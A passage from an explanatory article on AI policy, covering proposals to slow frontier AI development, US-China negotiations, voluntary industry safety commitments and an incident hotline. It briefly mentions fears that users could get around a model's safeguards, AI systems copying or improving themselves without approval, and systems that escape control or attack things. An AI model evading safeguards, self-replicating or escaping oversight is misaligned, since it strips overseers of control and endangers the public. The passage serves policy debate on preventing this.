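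A domestic slowdown might make such an agreement easier to reach. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation and brought in China afterwards. He suggested that leading companies should use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guessed that research and training were taking about half. By his rough estimate, this change would slow progress by a quarter to a half. It would slow China too, because so much Chinese progress relies on copying American work.

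### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because audits and resident evaluators would probably burden a small developer more than Anthropic. But it concerns who would benefit from the rules and doesn't settle whether a slowdown is needed.

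Kokotajlo thinks the US government could change its position quickly. He points out that the Trump administration opposed nearly all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to one deployment of Claude because it feared users could get around the safeguards.

He suspects that Chinese leaders don't yet worry much about losing control of AI and believe that time is on their side. As long as they believe both, they have little reason to sign. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might change their minds, and so might realising that America's advantage in chips will keep China behind. A critic of Plan A adds that a deal could make China richer while weakening the leaders who would have to approve it. Another commenter answers that those leaders would be in far more danger if America reached superintelligence first.

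In public, Chinese officials have favoured international cooperation without proposing a ceiling. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation and a balance between development and security. Some Chinese scientists went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where the computer scientist Andrew Yao and others joined Western researchers in calling for "red lines", including one that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That would limit a specific ability, but the scientists could not bind any government.

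The agreements governments have reached are much weaker. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how capable a model may be.

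Trump and Xi Jinping did not agree on a ceiling when Trump hosted Xi in September 2026. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline would let one government warn the other about a system that had escaped or attacked something, but it would not give either a way to count the other's chips or test its models. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement did not limit how capable an AI could be.
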